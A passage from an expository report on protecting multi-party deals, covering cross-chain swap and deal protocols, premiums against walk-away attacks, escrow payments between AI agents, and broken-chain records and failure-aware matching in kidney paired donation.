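5. Carol sends s to Bob's escrow program and receives the bitcoins. Bob can now see s.
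6. Bob sends s to Alice's escrow program and receives the alt-coins.

The order of escrow protects Bob and Carol because each gives up control of an asset only after seeing the promised payment in escrow. If Carol escrowed the car before Bob escrowed his bitcoins, Alice could use her secret to take the car while Carol had no bitcoins to claim.

The decreasing limits protect whoever learns the secret late. If Carol waits until just before 5Δ to take Bob's bitcoins, Bob still has Δ to see the secret and claim the alt-coins. If both escrows expired at 5Δ, he could lose his bitcoins and have no time to claim the alt-coins.

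If someone stops during the first three steps, all the owners get their assets back when the time limits pass. If someone stops after Alice has used the secret, only that person loses. For example, if Carol forgets to claim the bitcoins, Bob recovers them and Alice keeps the car. Alice can also hurt herself by revealing the secret too early, since Bob could take her alt-coins before the car is in escrow.

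### What the theorem promises

Herlihy represents a swap as a graph, with a point for each party and an arrow for each transfer. A graph is strongly connected if it is possible to get from any party to any other by following the arrows. He proves that for every strongly connected graph there is a protocol with these properties:

- If everyone follows the protocol, every transfer takes place.
- If others deviate, alone or together, a party that follows the protocol never gives anything up without receiving everything it was due.
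- No group of parties can do better by deviating together.

He also proves that the third property requires a strongly connected graph. If a graph is not strongly connected, it contains some parties who receive assets from the rest but send nothing back. The rest can complete the transfers among themselves, give those parties nothing and be better off. This doesn't work in a strongly connected graph. If a group withholds an asset from an outsider who follows the protocol, that outsider sends nothing, so the next party receives nothing and also sends nothing. Eventually the group itself fails to receive an asset.

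In the bicycle order, goods move only towards the city, so a graph of the goods alone is not strongly connected. Adding the payments fixes this by putting a return arrow on every link, but it also makes each pair of neighbours a cycle, so one secret is no longer enough. Herlihy's general protocol needs a set of "leaders", each with a secret, such that every cycle contains at least one leader. In the bicycle order, at least three of the six parties would have to be leaders. Each secret travels with the signatures of everyone who has passed it on, and its time limit depends on how many have signed.

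The theorem doesn't cover how often deals go through. Any of the six parties can still stop the bicycle order by refusing to put its assets in escrow, so the order is no more likely to complete than before. The protocol can reduce the losses from a collapse, but a firm avoids losing the 2 only if it can delay that spending until the deal is final.

Herlihy's third property also depends on his assumptions about what the parties want. He assumes, for instance, that no party would give up its own assets for half of those it was promised. *Cross-chain Swaps with Preferences* (2022) lets each party have its own ranking of the possible outcomes. A single party still cannot gain by deviating from Herlihy's protocol, but in some swaps a group can.

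### Simpler protocols

The general protocol is hard to use because setting its time limits requires finding the longest paths in the graph, a problem with no known efficient solution for large graphs. Its chains of signatures may also reveal to every party who is trading with whom, which firms often want to keep confidential. *On HTLC-Based Protocols for Multi-Party Cross-Chain Swaps* (Clark, Georgiou and colleagues, 2024) examines when ordinary escrow, with one hash lock and one time limit as in the Cadillac example, is sufficient.

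A protocol restricted to ordinary hash-locked escrows can work only if the graph divides into parts that join like the branches of a tree. Within each part, one party must lie on every cycle and be the only point where the part meets its parent. Clark and colleagues prove that these conditions are necessary and give a simple protocol for every graph that meets them. Checking a graph and computing everyone's instructions takes time proportional to the graph's size.

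The bicycle order passes this test if each party already holds what it must hand over. Every link is a two-party cycle, and neighbouring links share just one firm. But Clark and colleagues also show that in any atomic protocol of this type, nobody can claim anything until every escrow in the graph is in place. The mill's alloy would therefore stay in escrow until the city, five links away, had deposited its money.

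*Atomic Transfer Graphs* (Dübler, Badaloni and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of graphs, including those for payments that pass through several intermediaries. It turns the transfers into a game played in rounds. Apart from the party that starts, each party can collect what it is due once someone has collected from it. If nobody has, it can cancel its own outgoing transfer. The graph needs only one party that can be reached from all the others, so it does not have to be strongly connected. This is compatible with Herlihy's theorem because the protocol guarantees only that an honest party who pays also receives everything it was due. A group might still gain by deviating. The protocol also works on blockchains that support only very limited programming, such as Bitcoin.

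### From swaps to deals

Before a swap protocol begins, each party must own what it will hand over, but many traders do not. *Cross-chain Deals and Adversarial Commerce* (Herlihy, Liskov and Shrira, 2019) gives the example of a ticket broker, Alice. Bob will sell two theatre tickets for 100 coins, and Carol will pay 101 for them. Alice wants to buy Bob's tickets with Carol's money and keep one coin. She has neither the tickets nor the coins at the start, so she cannot put them in escrow.

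Herlihy and colleagues therefore replace the swap with what they call a deal, in which assets can change hands several times while they are in escrow. Bob deposits the tickets and Carol deposits 101 coins. For each asset, the escrow program records who will own it if the deal goes through and who will if the deal fails. Bob provisionally transfers the tickets to Alice, who transfers them to Carol. Carol provisionally transfers her 101 coins to Alice, who passes 100 to Bob. All three then check what they are due to receive and vote. If everyone votes to commit, the provisional owners become the real owners. Otherwise the tickets go back to Bob and the coins go back to Carol.

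The distributor in the bicycle order is in Alice's position because it intends to pay the assembler out of the city's payment. In a deal, the city's money could pass provisionally back to the mill, with each firm keeping its share. No firm would have to pay its supplier before its customer paid it.

Herlihy and colleagues require a deal protocol to have three properties. Safety means that every party that follows the protocol ends up with a result it considers acceptable. Weak liveness means that no such party's assets stay in escrow forever. Strong liveness means that all transfers take place if everyone follows the protocol and is willing to accept the proposed result.

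These properties do not include strict atomicity, which Herlihy and colleagues consider impossible when parties may behave in any way. In another of their examples, Alice is a currency broker who uses her own coins to speed up a trade between Bob and Carol. A virus stops her computer from communicating with Bob. Bob's side of the deal expires and he gets his coins back, but Carol's side goes through. Bob and Carol are satisfied, and Alice, whose machine deviated from the protocol, bears the loss.

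### Time limits or a shared ledger

Herlihy and colleagues offer two ways to run the vote. The first uses time limits and needs no central record. Each party votes on the blockchain that holds the asset it is waiting for, and the others copy that vote to the blockchains that matter to them.

Herlihy and colleagues let the deadline for a vote grow with the number of people who have signed it. A direct vote has to arrive within Δ, a vote that one person has forwarded within 2Δ, and so on. A fixed deadline for each voter would not work, because Alice might vote at the last moment on only one blockchain. If she voted on the coin blockchain, Carol would need an extra Δ to copy the vote to the ticket blockchain. If she voted on the ticket blockchain, Bob would need an extra Δ to copy it to the coin blockchain. The deadline on each blockchain would therefore have to be later than the deadline on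 the other.

The proof relies on Δ being long enough. *Hedging Against Sore Loser Attacks in Cross-Chain Transactions* (Xue and Herlihy, 2021) suggests around 12 hours, so a vote among six parties could take up to three days. If Δ is too short, even a careful party can lose everything. Suppose Bob collects the coins using Alice's and Carol's votes, and an attack then knocks Alice and Carol offline before they can copy his vote to the ticket blockchain. The ticket escrow expires, and Bob has both the coins and the tickets.

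The second method has no such deadlines. All parties vote on one shared ledger that records the votes in order. The deal goes through if everyone votes to commit before anyone votes to abort, and a party that no longer wants to wait can change its vote to abort. An attack on the shared ledger freezes the assets while it lasts, but does not send them to the wrong party. However, the parties have to trust whoever runs the ledger not to ignore their votes.

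Herlihy and colleagues outline why some centralisation of this kind is unavoidable when message delays have no reliable limit. At the start, a deal can still either succeed or fail, so a single step must eventually decide the outcome. Suppose a step on the coin blockchain could make the deal succeed and a step on the ticket blockchain could make it fail. If both happened at about the same time, nobody could tell which came first. The decisive steps must therefore all take place on one ledger that everyone consults.

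This brings back something like the coordinator in two-phase commit, although a group of machines can share the job. In one common design, a ledger with 3f + 1 operators gives correct results even if f of them are dishonest, so a ledger with four operators can tolerate one dishonest operator. The bicycle firms would have to choose between trusting a time limit and trusting a common ledger. If thousands of chains used the same ledger, its failure would stop them all at once. Separate time limits avoid this kind of common-cause failure.

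### Quitting when the price moves

A party can follow Herlihy's rules about who gets what and still do harm by walking away. Xue and Herlihy call this a sore loser attack. Suppose Alice puts tokens in escrow for 48 hours, and Bob is then supposed to escrow his own for 24 hours. If Alice's tokens fall in value before he does, Bob can leave. He loses nothing, but Alice cannot sell her tokens for two days. If Bob does escrow his tokens, Alice can do the same to him, because she can watch their price before deciding whether to reveal the secret.

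Each party is in effect giving the other a free option, the right to trade at a fixed price without the obligation to do so. An option is worth more when prices are volatile and when it lasts longer. Both parties therefore have a reason to run the protocol as slowly as the rules allow.

In financial markets, the holder of an option pays for it. Xue and Herlihy add a similar payment, which they call a premium. Before the main swap, each party deposits a small sum that the other receives if the depositor leaves at the wrong moment. The deposits must be unequal because a program on one blockchain has no access to events on another.

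Suppose Alice and Bob each want 1 unit as compensation for having their tokens tied up. Bob deposits 1 and Alice deposits 2. If Bob leaves after Alice has put her tokens in escrow, she receives his 1. If Alice leaves after both have put their tokens in escrow, Bob receives her 2 but loses his 1, which leaves him 1 ahead. His deposit goes to Alice, even though she is to blame, because the program holding it can detect only that nobody has claimed her tokens.

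The premiums create a smaller version of the original problem, because somebody has to deposit first. Xue and Herlihy reduce the risk by protecting large deposits with smaller ones. If each side is trading $1,000,000 and accepts premiums of 1%, three rounds of deposits bring the initial exposure down to

(3 × 1,000,000 + 1,000,000) / 100³ = $4.

More rounds can make the initial risk as small as the parties like, but cannot remove it.

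With several parties, the premiums have to pass along the chain, much like the damages in the economic model of the bicycle order. Let p be the compensation each party wants for a tied-up asset. In the Cadillac swap, under Xue and Herlihy's formula for failures to pass on the secret, Alice deposits 3p for Carol, Carol deposits 2p for Bob, and Bob deposits p for Alice. If Alice never reveals the secret, Carol receives 3p and pays 2p, and Bob receives 2p and pays p, so each gains p and Alice loses 2p. A second set of deposits covers failures to put assets in escrow.

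The largest deposits grow in proportion to the number of parties if only one route connects any two of them, as in the bicycle order. If everyone trades with everyone else, the largest deposits grow exponentially unless the parties add more rounds of small deposits.

A premium resembles the penalty in a levelled commitment contract, except that a party cannot escape it by going bankrupt, since the money is already in escrow. But it is designed to compensate for delay. Xue and Herlihy prove that a party receives at least p for each tied-up asset, and p can be far less than the profit the party expected from the deal. If Bob would lose 5% by completing a swap and the premium is 1%, he will still leave. In the bicycle order, the frame builder's departure costs the other parties 60, and a premium that covered only a few days' use of their money would hardly affect whether it leaves.

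Extra deposits also require more blockchain transactions, each with a fee and a delay. A plain two-party swap takes four transactions, while Xue and Herlihy's version takes six. *4-Swap* (Singh and Mandal, 2025) brings the number back to four by combining each party's premium with its main deposit.

Their protocol also deals with bribery. When Alice claims Bob's tokens, her claim makes the secret public. Bob could pay the blockchain's operators to delay her claim until the time limit passes, use the secret to take her tokens, and then recover his own. Singh and Mandal adapt an earlier scheme in which a briber's transaction reveals the code that lets the operators seize the briber's deposit. They do not cover the reverse case, in which the operators bribe the parties. They also assume that a party would lose more by forfeiting a premium than it would gain from the exchange. A large price move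 could make that assumption false. The protocol is for two parties, so it would not by itself protect a chain.

### Payments between AI agents

Agents that buy services online already face the problem of whether payment or work comes first. x402 is a payment system in which a server answers an agent's request with a price and the agent pays in cryptocurrency. *A402* (2026) points out that a provider paid first can keep the money and withhold the result, while one that works first may never be paid.

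*A402* addresses this by running the service in protected hardware that can provide evidence of what it has done. A special digital signature ties the payment to the result, so that the payment becomes final if and only if the service has run correctly and delivered its output. This works for a database query or a calculation, which the hardware can carry out itself, but not for making physical goods such as a bicycle frame.

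*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), a study of an agent registry on public blockchains, describes another system, a marketplace where the client pays into a shared escrow. The provider later receives the payment, minus fees for the platform and an evaluator. Each of these systems protects a sale between one buyer and one seller. If an agent resells the service to a third party, that second sale needs its own protection, and neither system cancels one sale if the other fails.

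### Goods, bad terms and waiting

Herlihy's theorem assumes that every transfer of value appears on a blockchain. He jokes that Carol could break this assumption by having a drone deliver the Cadillac to Alice without recording the transfer. The opposite problem, a recorded transfer that doesn't deliver the expected value, is more likely in practice. The protocol can give Alice the title to a car that has no engine without contradicting the proof.

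This is a serious limit for the bicycle order. Escrow can hold the city's money and perhaps the title to finished goods, but not frames that nobody has welded yet or a promise to service the bicycles for five years. The firms could appoint an inspector and release the money when the inspector reports that the frames have arrived, but the guarantee would then depend on the inspector's reliability. If the frame builder never delivers, the city gets its money back, but the tube maker is left with the tubes it made for the order.

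The proofs also take the terms as given. In one of Herlihy and colleagues' examples, Carol mistakenly sends 1,001 coins instead of 101, everyone votes to commit, and Alice earns a commission of 901. The deal's safety property still holds because it protects only parties that follow the agreed terms. Similarly, an agent that misreads a price per box as a price per frame could lose money in an atomic deal that executes correctly. The check before the vote is the last chance to catch such a mistake, and Shekkizhar and colleagues' tests suggest that agents may skip it. After the vote, the escrow programs cannot reverse the transfers, so the principal would have to persuade the other side to return the money or go to court.

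An all-or-nothing rule can destroy value. Suppose a seventh firm joins the bicycle order to supply bells. If it drops out, a strictly atomic deal cancels the bicycles too, even though the city would have been willing to buy its bells elsewhere. Herlihy and colleagues let parties say they would accept a partial result, but both of their protocols still need every party's vote, so the firms would do better to leave the bells out of the deal.

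Finally, a party that gets its assets back counts as no worse off, however long it has waited. Herlihy mentions this inconvenience only in a footnote, and notes elsewhere that someone could repeatedly propose attractive swaps and abandon them just to tie up other people's assets. The wait is days with tokens, but it could be months if the city had to keep its money in escrow while five firms made bicycles. At 6% annual interest, four months in escrow costs 2% of the price even if every firm delivers on time.

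## What kidney exchange records show about broken chains

Surgeons cannot put a kidney in escrow and return it if another party drops out, so kidney exchange programmes protect patients mainly through the order and timing of operations. Their records show how often exchanges still fail. In the United States, exchange accounted for one in five living-donor kidney transplants in 2021, according to *Temporal trends in kidney paired donation in the United States* by Garg, Thiessen and colleagues.

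### Why the order of operations matters

In the smallest cycle, two patients swap donors. If the first patient's donor gives a kidney on Monday and the second patient's donor backs out on Tuesday, the first patient has no kidney and nothing left to exchange, because their donor cannot give another. Hospitals prevent this by operating on everyone in a cycle at the same time. *Kidney Exchange and the Alliance for Paired Donation*, an account of a non-profit American exchange programme, reports that a cycle of two pairs needs four operating rooms and four surgical teams, and a cycle of three pairs needs six of each. Hospitals rarely attempt cycles of more than three pairs.

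A non-directed donor, who offers a kidney without a particular recipient in mind, makes a safer order possible. This donor gives to the first patient, whose own donor then gives to the second patient, and so on. Every patient receives a kidney before their own donor gives one. If the first patient's donor withdraws, the second patient misses a transplant, but that patient's donor still has a kidney to offer, so the pair can join another chain.

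Because a withdrawal does less harm in this order, the operations no longer have to be simultaneous. The Alliance for Paired Donation began the first long chain of this kind in July 2007. It arranged a few transplants at a time, and the last donor in each group waited until the Alliance had found the next group. Such donors, called bridge donors, give more than a day after their own intended recipient has received a kidney. By March 2008 the chain had reached ten transplants. The eleventh donor had blood type AB, which suits few patients in an exchange, and waited three years before donating. The chain ended after sixteen transplants.

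The sequence works because the first donor wants nothing in return. No firm in the bicycle order could fill that role, because they all expect payment.

### How often chains broke

The most detailed records come from the National Kidney Registry, a non-profit that arranges exchanges among American hospitals. Cowan, Gritsch and colleagues (2017), in *Broken Chains and Reneging*, reviewed all the registry's transplants from 2008 to May 2016. They counted a chain as broken if it was cancelled partway through because of a problem with a donor, recipient or surgeon. Of 344 chains, 20 (5.8%) broke, as did one of 78 cycles.

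The chains produced 1,568 transplants, so there was about one break for every 78 transplants. If each link in the bicycle order had a similar risk, about 1.3%, all five contracts would complete 94% of the time, compared with 77% at the economic model's 5% risk. A chain of twenty links would complete a little over three-quarters of the time.

Chains most often broke because of the bridge donor's health. In eight cases the donor developed a medical problem or was found to have one, such as a shoulder injury, prostate cancer or severe tinnitus; one of the eight had become pregnant. In six cases the donor chose not to proceed, and in four the recipient's surgeon declined the kidney. One chain broke because surgeons had to abandon the donor's operation, and another because the recipient had a medical problem.

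Six of the registry's 407 bridge donors (1.5%) chose not to proceed. One had waited a long time and been through many failed blood tests and large changes at work and at home. Another stopped responding after their intended recipient received a kidney. A third withdrew under pressure from a spouse after some laboratory results changed, although the hospital still considered the donor suitable.

The total number of breaks is probably more reliable than the split by cause. Hospitals reported the causes voluntarily and might describe a donor's change of heart as a medical problem to spare the donor embarrassment. *Analysis of Broken Chains in Kidney Paired Donation* (Cowan, Sinacore and colleagues, 2016), which summarized largely the same records, listed only one donor as having reneged and gave "no reason" for four other breaks. The registry's own list gives the cause of a 2009 break as "Medical",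 while the later review counts it as the donor's choice.

The 2017 review's researchers also had ties to the registry they were studying. One author worked for it and another sat on its medical board, and hospitals pay the registry to arrange exchanges. These ties are a reason for caution about the review's more reassuring conclusions, though they don't make the counts wrong.

One of those conclusions is that breaks have no significant effect on chain length. Broken chains averaged 4.8 transplants and the others 4.6. But with only 20 broken chains of widely varying lengths, a difference of one or two transplants could easily go undetected. The 2016 summary reported an average of 4.05 for broken chains, and one additional chain of 19 transplants would be enough to raise that average to 4.8.

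The comparison is also biased, because longer chains have more opportunities to break. If every transplant carries the same risk of a break, the chains that break will tend to be those that would otherwise have been unusually long. Breaks could therefore prevent many transplants even if broken and completed chains had the same average length.

### Withdrawals and waiting time

The pooled withdrawal rate is 1.5%, but the rate changed greatly over time. The table combines yearly figures from the National Kidney Registry's *Paired Exchange Results* (2019) with the review's count, up to 2015, of donors who chose not to proceed.

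| Period | Chains started | Broken chains | Bridge donors | Average wait of bridge donors | Donors who chose not to proceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–2009 | 13 | 5 | 38 | 58 days | 5 |
| 2010–2015 | 311 | 14 | 329 | 28 days | 1 |
| 2016–2018 | 516 | 8 | 194 | 14 days | 3 or 4 |

The last figure is uncertain because the registry's list has three entries for donors who reneged and one for a "Late Stage Donor Decline", which could have been a medical decision. The registry started another 175 chains in the first half of 2019, and none had broken when it published the report.

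The share of chains that broke fell from 38% in the first two years to 1.6% in 2016–2018, partly because the registry began to favour frequent short chains over a few long ones. The number of broken chains per transplant also fell, from about 1.2% (19 in the registry's first 1,593 transplants, up to the end of 2015) to about 0.5% (eight in 1,480 transplants in 2016–2018).

Before these records existed, researchers had to guess how many bridge donors would withdraw. Gentry, Montgomery and colleagues (2009), in *The roles of dominos and nonsimultaneous chains in kidney paired donation*, simulated two years of exchanges. They compared chains that used bridge donors with short simultaneous chains that ended with a patient on the deceased-donor waiting list. Each non-directed donor led to 1.90 transplants on average with bridge donors and 1.99 without them, a difference small enough to be due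 to chance.

Cowan and colleagues describe a simulation that assumed 5% of bridge donors would withdraw each month. Withdrawals broke 17 of the 48 simulated chains, or 35%. They compare this with 344 real chains, of which six, or 1.7%, broke because a donor chose not to proceed. The simulated share is about twenty times the real one, but the assumed withdrawal rate may not be too high by the same factor, because the share of chains that break also depends on how long donors wait and how many of them each chain uses.

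Monthly rates give a fairer comparison. The bridge donors in the first two rows of the table waited about 370 months in total, and six withdrew, which is 1.6% a month. The 5% assumed in the simulation was about three times the actual rate for the whole period. But the rate in 2008 and 2009 was about 7% a month, so 5% was a reasonable guess at the time. In 2016–2018 the rate was 3% or 4%.

These rates are based on so few withdrawals that one or two more would change them a lot. Still, the later figures suggest that the registry kept withdrawals rare partly by giving donors less time to withdraw. Most chains in 2016–2018 had no bridge donor. Other things also changed after 2009, so the records don't show the effect of shorter waits alone.

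*Kidney Exchange and the Alliance for Paired Donation* raises a different objection, that the simulation limited chains with bridge donors to three transplants in each round of matching. When the Alliance's researchers allowed more than three per round, chains with bridge donors did better. They estimate that a limit of three transplants per chain would have reduced the number of transplants by at least 12%. The Alliance's founder co-wrote the article, but Johns Hopkins Hospital, whose team had argued against these chains, later adopted them too.

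The registry's donors are unusually committed, since it enrols them only after medical, surgical and psychiatric evaluations. Payment is illegal, so another patient can't offer a bridge donor money to leave the chain. The kidney records therefore show how often people withdraw when they neither lose nor gain money by doing so. Agents with profitable alternatives could withdraw much more often.

### Failures on the day of surgery

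Seven of the 20 broken chains failed on the day of a planned operation, as did the one broken cycle. In four of these chains, the recipient's surgeon declined a kidney. In the other three, surgeons had to abandon a donor's operation, a recipient had a medical problem, or a donor was ill on the day and later chose not to proceed.

These failures are especially dangerous because hospitals often carry out several operations in a chain on the same day. A patient's surgeon may reject the kidney that arrives after the patient's own donor has already given one to somebody else. The patient then has neither a kidney nor a donor, which the order of a chain is meant to prevent. The same risk arises when hospitals perform the operations out of order for convenience.

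In all four cases where a kidney was rejected, the donor's hospital found another patient for it. One of those patients belonged to an incompatible pair already enrolled with the registry, so that patient's donor could make the next donation in the chain. This was the only one of the seven broken chains that the registry repaired the same day, and it led to seven more transplants.

That repair needed a suitable replacement nearby and an organisation that knew about every pair in the exchange. The bicycle order has neither.

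### Matches that fail before surgery

The break rate of 5.8% leaves out every exchange that failed before its first operation. In 2016 the registry made about 3,500 match offers, each proposing a particular donor for a particular patient. About 1,200 reached a crossmatch, a laboratory test of whether the patient's antibodies would attack the donor's cells. These offers led to only 399 transplants, so nearly nine out of ten failed.

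An offer that fails at this stage wastes time and laboratory work, but every donor can still donate. Much of the registry's success after surgery begins probably comes from rejecting bad matches beforehand. If a chain of AI agents went straight from offer to binding contract, many of those failures would likely happen after the agents had committed, when they would do more damage.

The share of the registry's crossmatches that did not lead to a transplant fell from more than half in 2016 to 19% in the second quarter of 2019. About two-thirds of offers still failed before reaching a crossmatch. This suggests that the registry got better at choosing which matches to test, even though hospitals were no more willing to accept its offers.

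Data from a separate federal programme give a rare measurement of how failures spread. Leishman, Stewart and colleagues (2015), in *Reasons for Match Offer Refusals and Efforts to Reduce Them*, report that only 8% of the programme's matches led to a transplant. They analysed 332 matches that failed between January and September 2014. Hospitals or patients refused 160 of them. The patient's hospital had accepted the other 172, but these failed because somebody refused another match in the same exchange.

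On average, then, each refusal caused slightly more than one other match to fail. But some of those 172 matches would have failed later for their own reasons, so not all were cascades in the strict sense. Only 12 had already passed a crossmatch. The true share of cascades among the failed matches is therefore between about 4%, if only those 12 count, and 52%, if all 172 do.

About a third of the refusals involved crossmatch problems, and another third concerned the donor's age, medical history or similar factors. Just over a fifth involved the patient, most often because another exchange programme had made a competing offer. Patients, like firms, sometimes leave for a better alternative. The federal programme had already responded to its high failure rate in 2012 by limiting each group of transplants in a chain to four. Leishman and colleagues were also considering matching algorithms that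 allow for the risk of failure.

Fumo, Reece and colleagues (2015), in *Matching Strategies in Kidney Paired Donation*, followed 447 offers of whole cycles or chains at the Alliance for Paired Donation from 2007 to 2014. The success rate was 26.6% for chains and 14.5% for cycles. Chains likely did better in part because a cycle needs every match to work, while a chain can stop early and still leave some patients with transplants. However, the Alliance did not assign offers to cycles or chains at random, so the patients in the two groups may have differed.

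Fumo, Kapoor and colleagues (2015), in *Historical Matching Strategies in Kidney Paired Donation*, looked at why the Alliance's offers failed. Three predictable causes made up 59% of the total:

- The crossmatch showed that the patient would probably reject the kidney (28%).
- The hospital declined the donor (17%).
- The pair had already received a transplant through another programme, and the hospital had not removed them from the Alliance's list (14%).

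The last cause is a failure to update shared information. An agent in a supply chain could make the same mistake by continuing to offer machine time that its principal had sold to someone else.

Hospitals' refusals were harder to reduce. Fumo and colleagues found that hospitals repeatedly turned down donors for reasons they could have given in advance. One hospital refused any donor whose height differed from the patient's by more than six inches, a rule no other hospital used. Hospitals could enter such rules in the Alliance's software, but some kept them loose on purpose. A hospital that normally refused donors over 65 might still want an older donor whose kidney was an excellent match, so it left out the age limit and then had to refuse many other older donors by hand.

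The same choice between loose and strict limits will arise with AI agents. If a principal sets loose limits, its agent may keep making provisional deals that the principal doesn't want. Each time the principal refuses one, the deals linked to it may fail too.

Faster computers wouldn't prevent most of these failures. The Alliance searches for new matches every weekday, and its software typically finds the best set among about 200 pairs in three minutes or less. The slow part comes afterwards, when laboratories test blood samples and hospitals decide whether to accept.

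### Repair and backup rules

After several early breaks, the National Kidney Registry changed its rules to catch medical problems sooner. Hospitals now must upload scans of a donor's kidneys for the recipient's hospital to review, and donors with borderline kidney function need an additional test. Cowan and colleagues think that two of the medical problems behind broken chains, a suspicious cyst and a decline in kidney function, might have been found earlier under such rules.

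The registry also made waiting easier for donors by freezing samples of their blood, so they don't have to return to a laboratory each time it proposes a new match. Cowan and colleagues suggest that this might have prevented the first withdrawal, by the donor who had been through many failed crossmatches. They also argue against a single maximum waiting time, because some donors can wait for months without difficulty and others should not wait at all.

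Both hospitals must name a backup patient from their local waiting lists in case an exchange fails on the day of surgery. If a hospital rejects a kidney and returns it to the donor's hospital for another patient, the rejecting hospital pays the shipping and related costs. This resembles a small withdrawal penalty, but it falls on the hospital, and a donor who withdraws pays nothing. After a failure, the registry also tries to cancel or postpone the remaining operations. If it is too late to stop a donor's operation, the registry looks for another donor for the patient who would otherwise receive no kidney.

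If a patient's donor has given a kidney but the patient hasn't received one, the patient gets priority in later chains. The registry will arrange a new chain that ends with this patient even if a different chain would produce more transplants. Only earlier non-directed donors who now need a kidney rank higher. In effect, patients waiting for an exchange insure one another against broken chains, since some wait longer so that a patient left without a kidney can get one.

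According to Cowan and colleagues, every recipient in a broken chain later received a transplant, typically within six months of rejoining the registry's active list. The harm was therefore mostly delay, although months can matter a great deal to someone with kidney failure.

The federal programme adopted this kind of protection later. *Revising Kidney Paired Donation Pilot Program Priority Points* (2015), a proposal from OPTN, the national organ transplant network, calls patients in this position "orphan candidates". It proposes a remedy for them, which the programme's policy lacked, although the programme had had no such patients by June 2015.

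The registry's record can't show which of these rules matter most, because the registry introduced them alongside shorter waits and shorter chains. The rules also depend on conditions that most supply chains lack. The registry knows every pair, chooses every match and can give one patient priority over another. A kidney at the end of a chain also always had a recipient, because about 100,000 Americans were waiting for a deceased donor's kidney in the mid-2010s.

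### Vouchers

The registry has since moved towards having the donor give a kidney first, which reverses the original order. The intended recipient gets a voucher for priority in receiving a kidney from a later chain. A standard voucher is for a recipient who already needs a transplant, while a family voucher is for healthy relatives who may never need one. By 2019 a donor could name up to five family members.

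Vouchers spread quickly, and by mid-2019 voucher donors were starting most of the registry's chains. The National Kidney Registry (2022) reported that 89% of donors who would once have given without a recipient in mind were choosing family vouchers, and that 60% of donors in incompatible pairs were giving through standard vouchers.

A voucher donor cannot withdraw after the recipient's transplant, because the donor's operation comes first. The donor can also choose a convenient date instead of waiting for a match. But the recipient then depends on the registry to find a kidney later, which simultaneous surgery was meant to avoid. In the registry's figures for 2018, three-quarters of voucher recipients who needed a kidney waited no more than 90 days, and about 1% waited more than a year.

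Voucher holders depend on a steady supply of new donors. The National Kidney Registry has been growing, from 1,439 transplants in 2023 to an expected total of about 1,700 in 2024 (*Quarterly Report*, 2024). If donations fell sharply or the registry closed, many holders could lose their protection at once, including some whose relatives had donated years earlier. Vouchers therefore replace many small risks that a donor will withdraw with a shared dependence on one organisation.

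They also make the older break rates a less useful guide to current practice. The 2024 report has several charts on how long voucher patients wait but, unlike the 2019 report, no table of broken chains.

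## Computer studies of kidney matches that allow for failure

Kidney exchange programmes use software to decide which cycles and chains to attempt. Many have it look for the largest set of transplants in the current pool, which treats every planned transplant as certain. Barkel, Colley and colleagues (2025), in *Operational research approaches and mathematical models for kidney exchange*, report that around 69% of the transplants that Britain's national programme selected from 2019 to 2023 went ahead, and in the American federal programme the share has been far lower. Researchers have therefore designed software that counts expected transplants instead, meaning the average number that would take place if a programme could try the same plan many times.

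### Planned and expected transplants

Suppose each planned transplant would succeed with probability p, independently of the others. A cycle of k transplants goes ahead only if all k would succeed, so on average it yields k·pᵏ transplants. A chain of k transplants can proceed in order until one fails. The first happens with probability p, the second with probability p² and so on, so on average the chain yields p + p² + … + pᵏ transplants.

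At p = 0.7, a three-way cycle yields an average of 3 × 0.343, or 1.03 transplants, a two-way cycle yields 0.98, and a three-step chain yields 1.53. Software that counts planned transplants scores the three-way cycle and the chain equally, at 3, although the chain yields about 50% more transplants on average.

| Chance that each transplant succeeds | Two-way cycle | Three-way cycle | Three-step chain |
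|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.88 |
| 0.6 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 1.18 |
| 0.7 | 0.98 | 1.03 | 1.53 |
| 0.9 | 1.62 | 2.19 | 2.44 |

Adding a third pair to a two-way swap increases the expected number of transplants only if 3p³ is greater than 2p², which means that p must be above 2/3. Adding a fourth pair increases it further only if p is above 3/4.

Making a chain longer never reduces its expected yield, but the gains shrink quickly. Even an endless chain yields only p/(1 − p) transplants on average, or 2.33 at p = 0.7, and the pairs near its end might do more good elsewhere. Suppose one non-directed donor can start a chain of five transplants. A second can either give to a patient outside the chain or take over the chain from its third patient. At p = 0.7, the first option plans six transplants and yields 2.64 on average. The second plans only five but yields 2.72, because an early failure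 cancels fewer later transplants in two short chains than in one long one.

*Failure-Aware Kidney Exchange* (Dickerson, Procaccia and Sandholm, 2019) uses the same arrangement to prove more generally that, in large random pools of hard-to-match patients, some plan almost always beats every largest plan by a margin that grows in proportion to the pool's size.

The advantage of chains over cycles depends on the programme's rules. Bidkhori, Dickerson and colleagues (*Kidney Exchange with Inhomogeneous Edge Existence Uncertainty*, 2020) note that some exchanges cancel a whole chain if one transplant in it fails. Under that rule, if each transplant has a probability p = 0.7 of going ahead, a three-step chain produces an average of 1.03 transplants, the same as a three-way cycle.

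### Failure-aware matching

Dickerson, Procaccia and Sandholm tested their method on 161 real pools from the American federal programme, from October 2010 to November 2014. They maintain the programme's matching software, so they had detailed data but also a stake in the subject.

Dickerson and colleagues first had to estimate how often a match fails. In the programme's early records, 7% of matches led to a transplant, 16% failed a crossmatch, and the rest had unknown crossmatch results. About 30% of the matches with known results had passed, so they assumed a failure rate of 70%. They consider this optimistic because it ignores illness, competing offers and other causes. In a second version, a quarter of possible transplants had failure rates below 20% and the rest had rates above 80%, which kept the average at 70%.

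The software gives every possible cycle and chain its expected value, then looks for the combination with the highest total in which no pair appears twice. This is hard to compute because the number of possible chains grows exponentially with their length. Dickerson and colleagues start with a small selection of cycles and chains and add others only if they could improve the total. They stop extending a chain once even an endless extension would not justify the pairs it used up. Within an hour, a standard commercial solver finished just one of 128 simulated pools of 100 pairs, while their solver finished 121. Their solver finished 38 of 128 pools of 900 pairs, but none of the pools of 1,000.

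Failure-aware matching raised the expected number of transplants per pool from 0.52 to 0.67 when every transplant had a 70% failure rate, and from 0.51 to 1.89 with the mixed rates. The second gain is much larger because the software can select the reliable matches, but this assumes that those matches can be identified in advance. Both gains come from simulated failures rather than from transplants counted in a programme that adopted the method.

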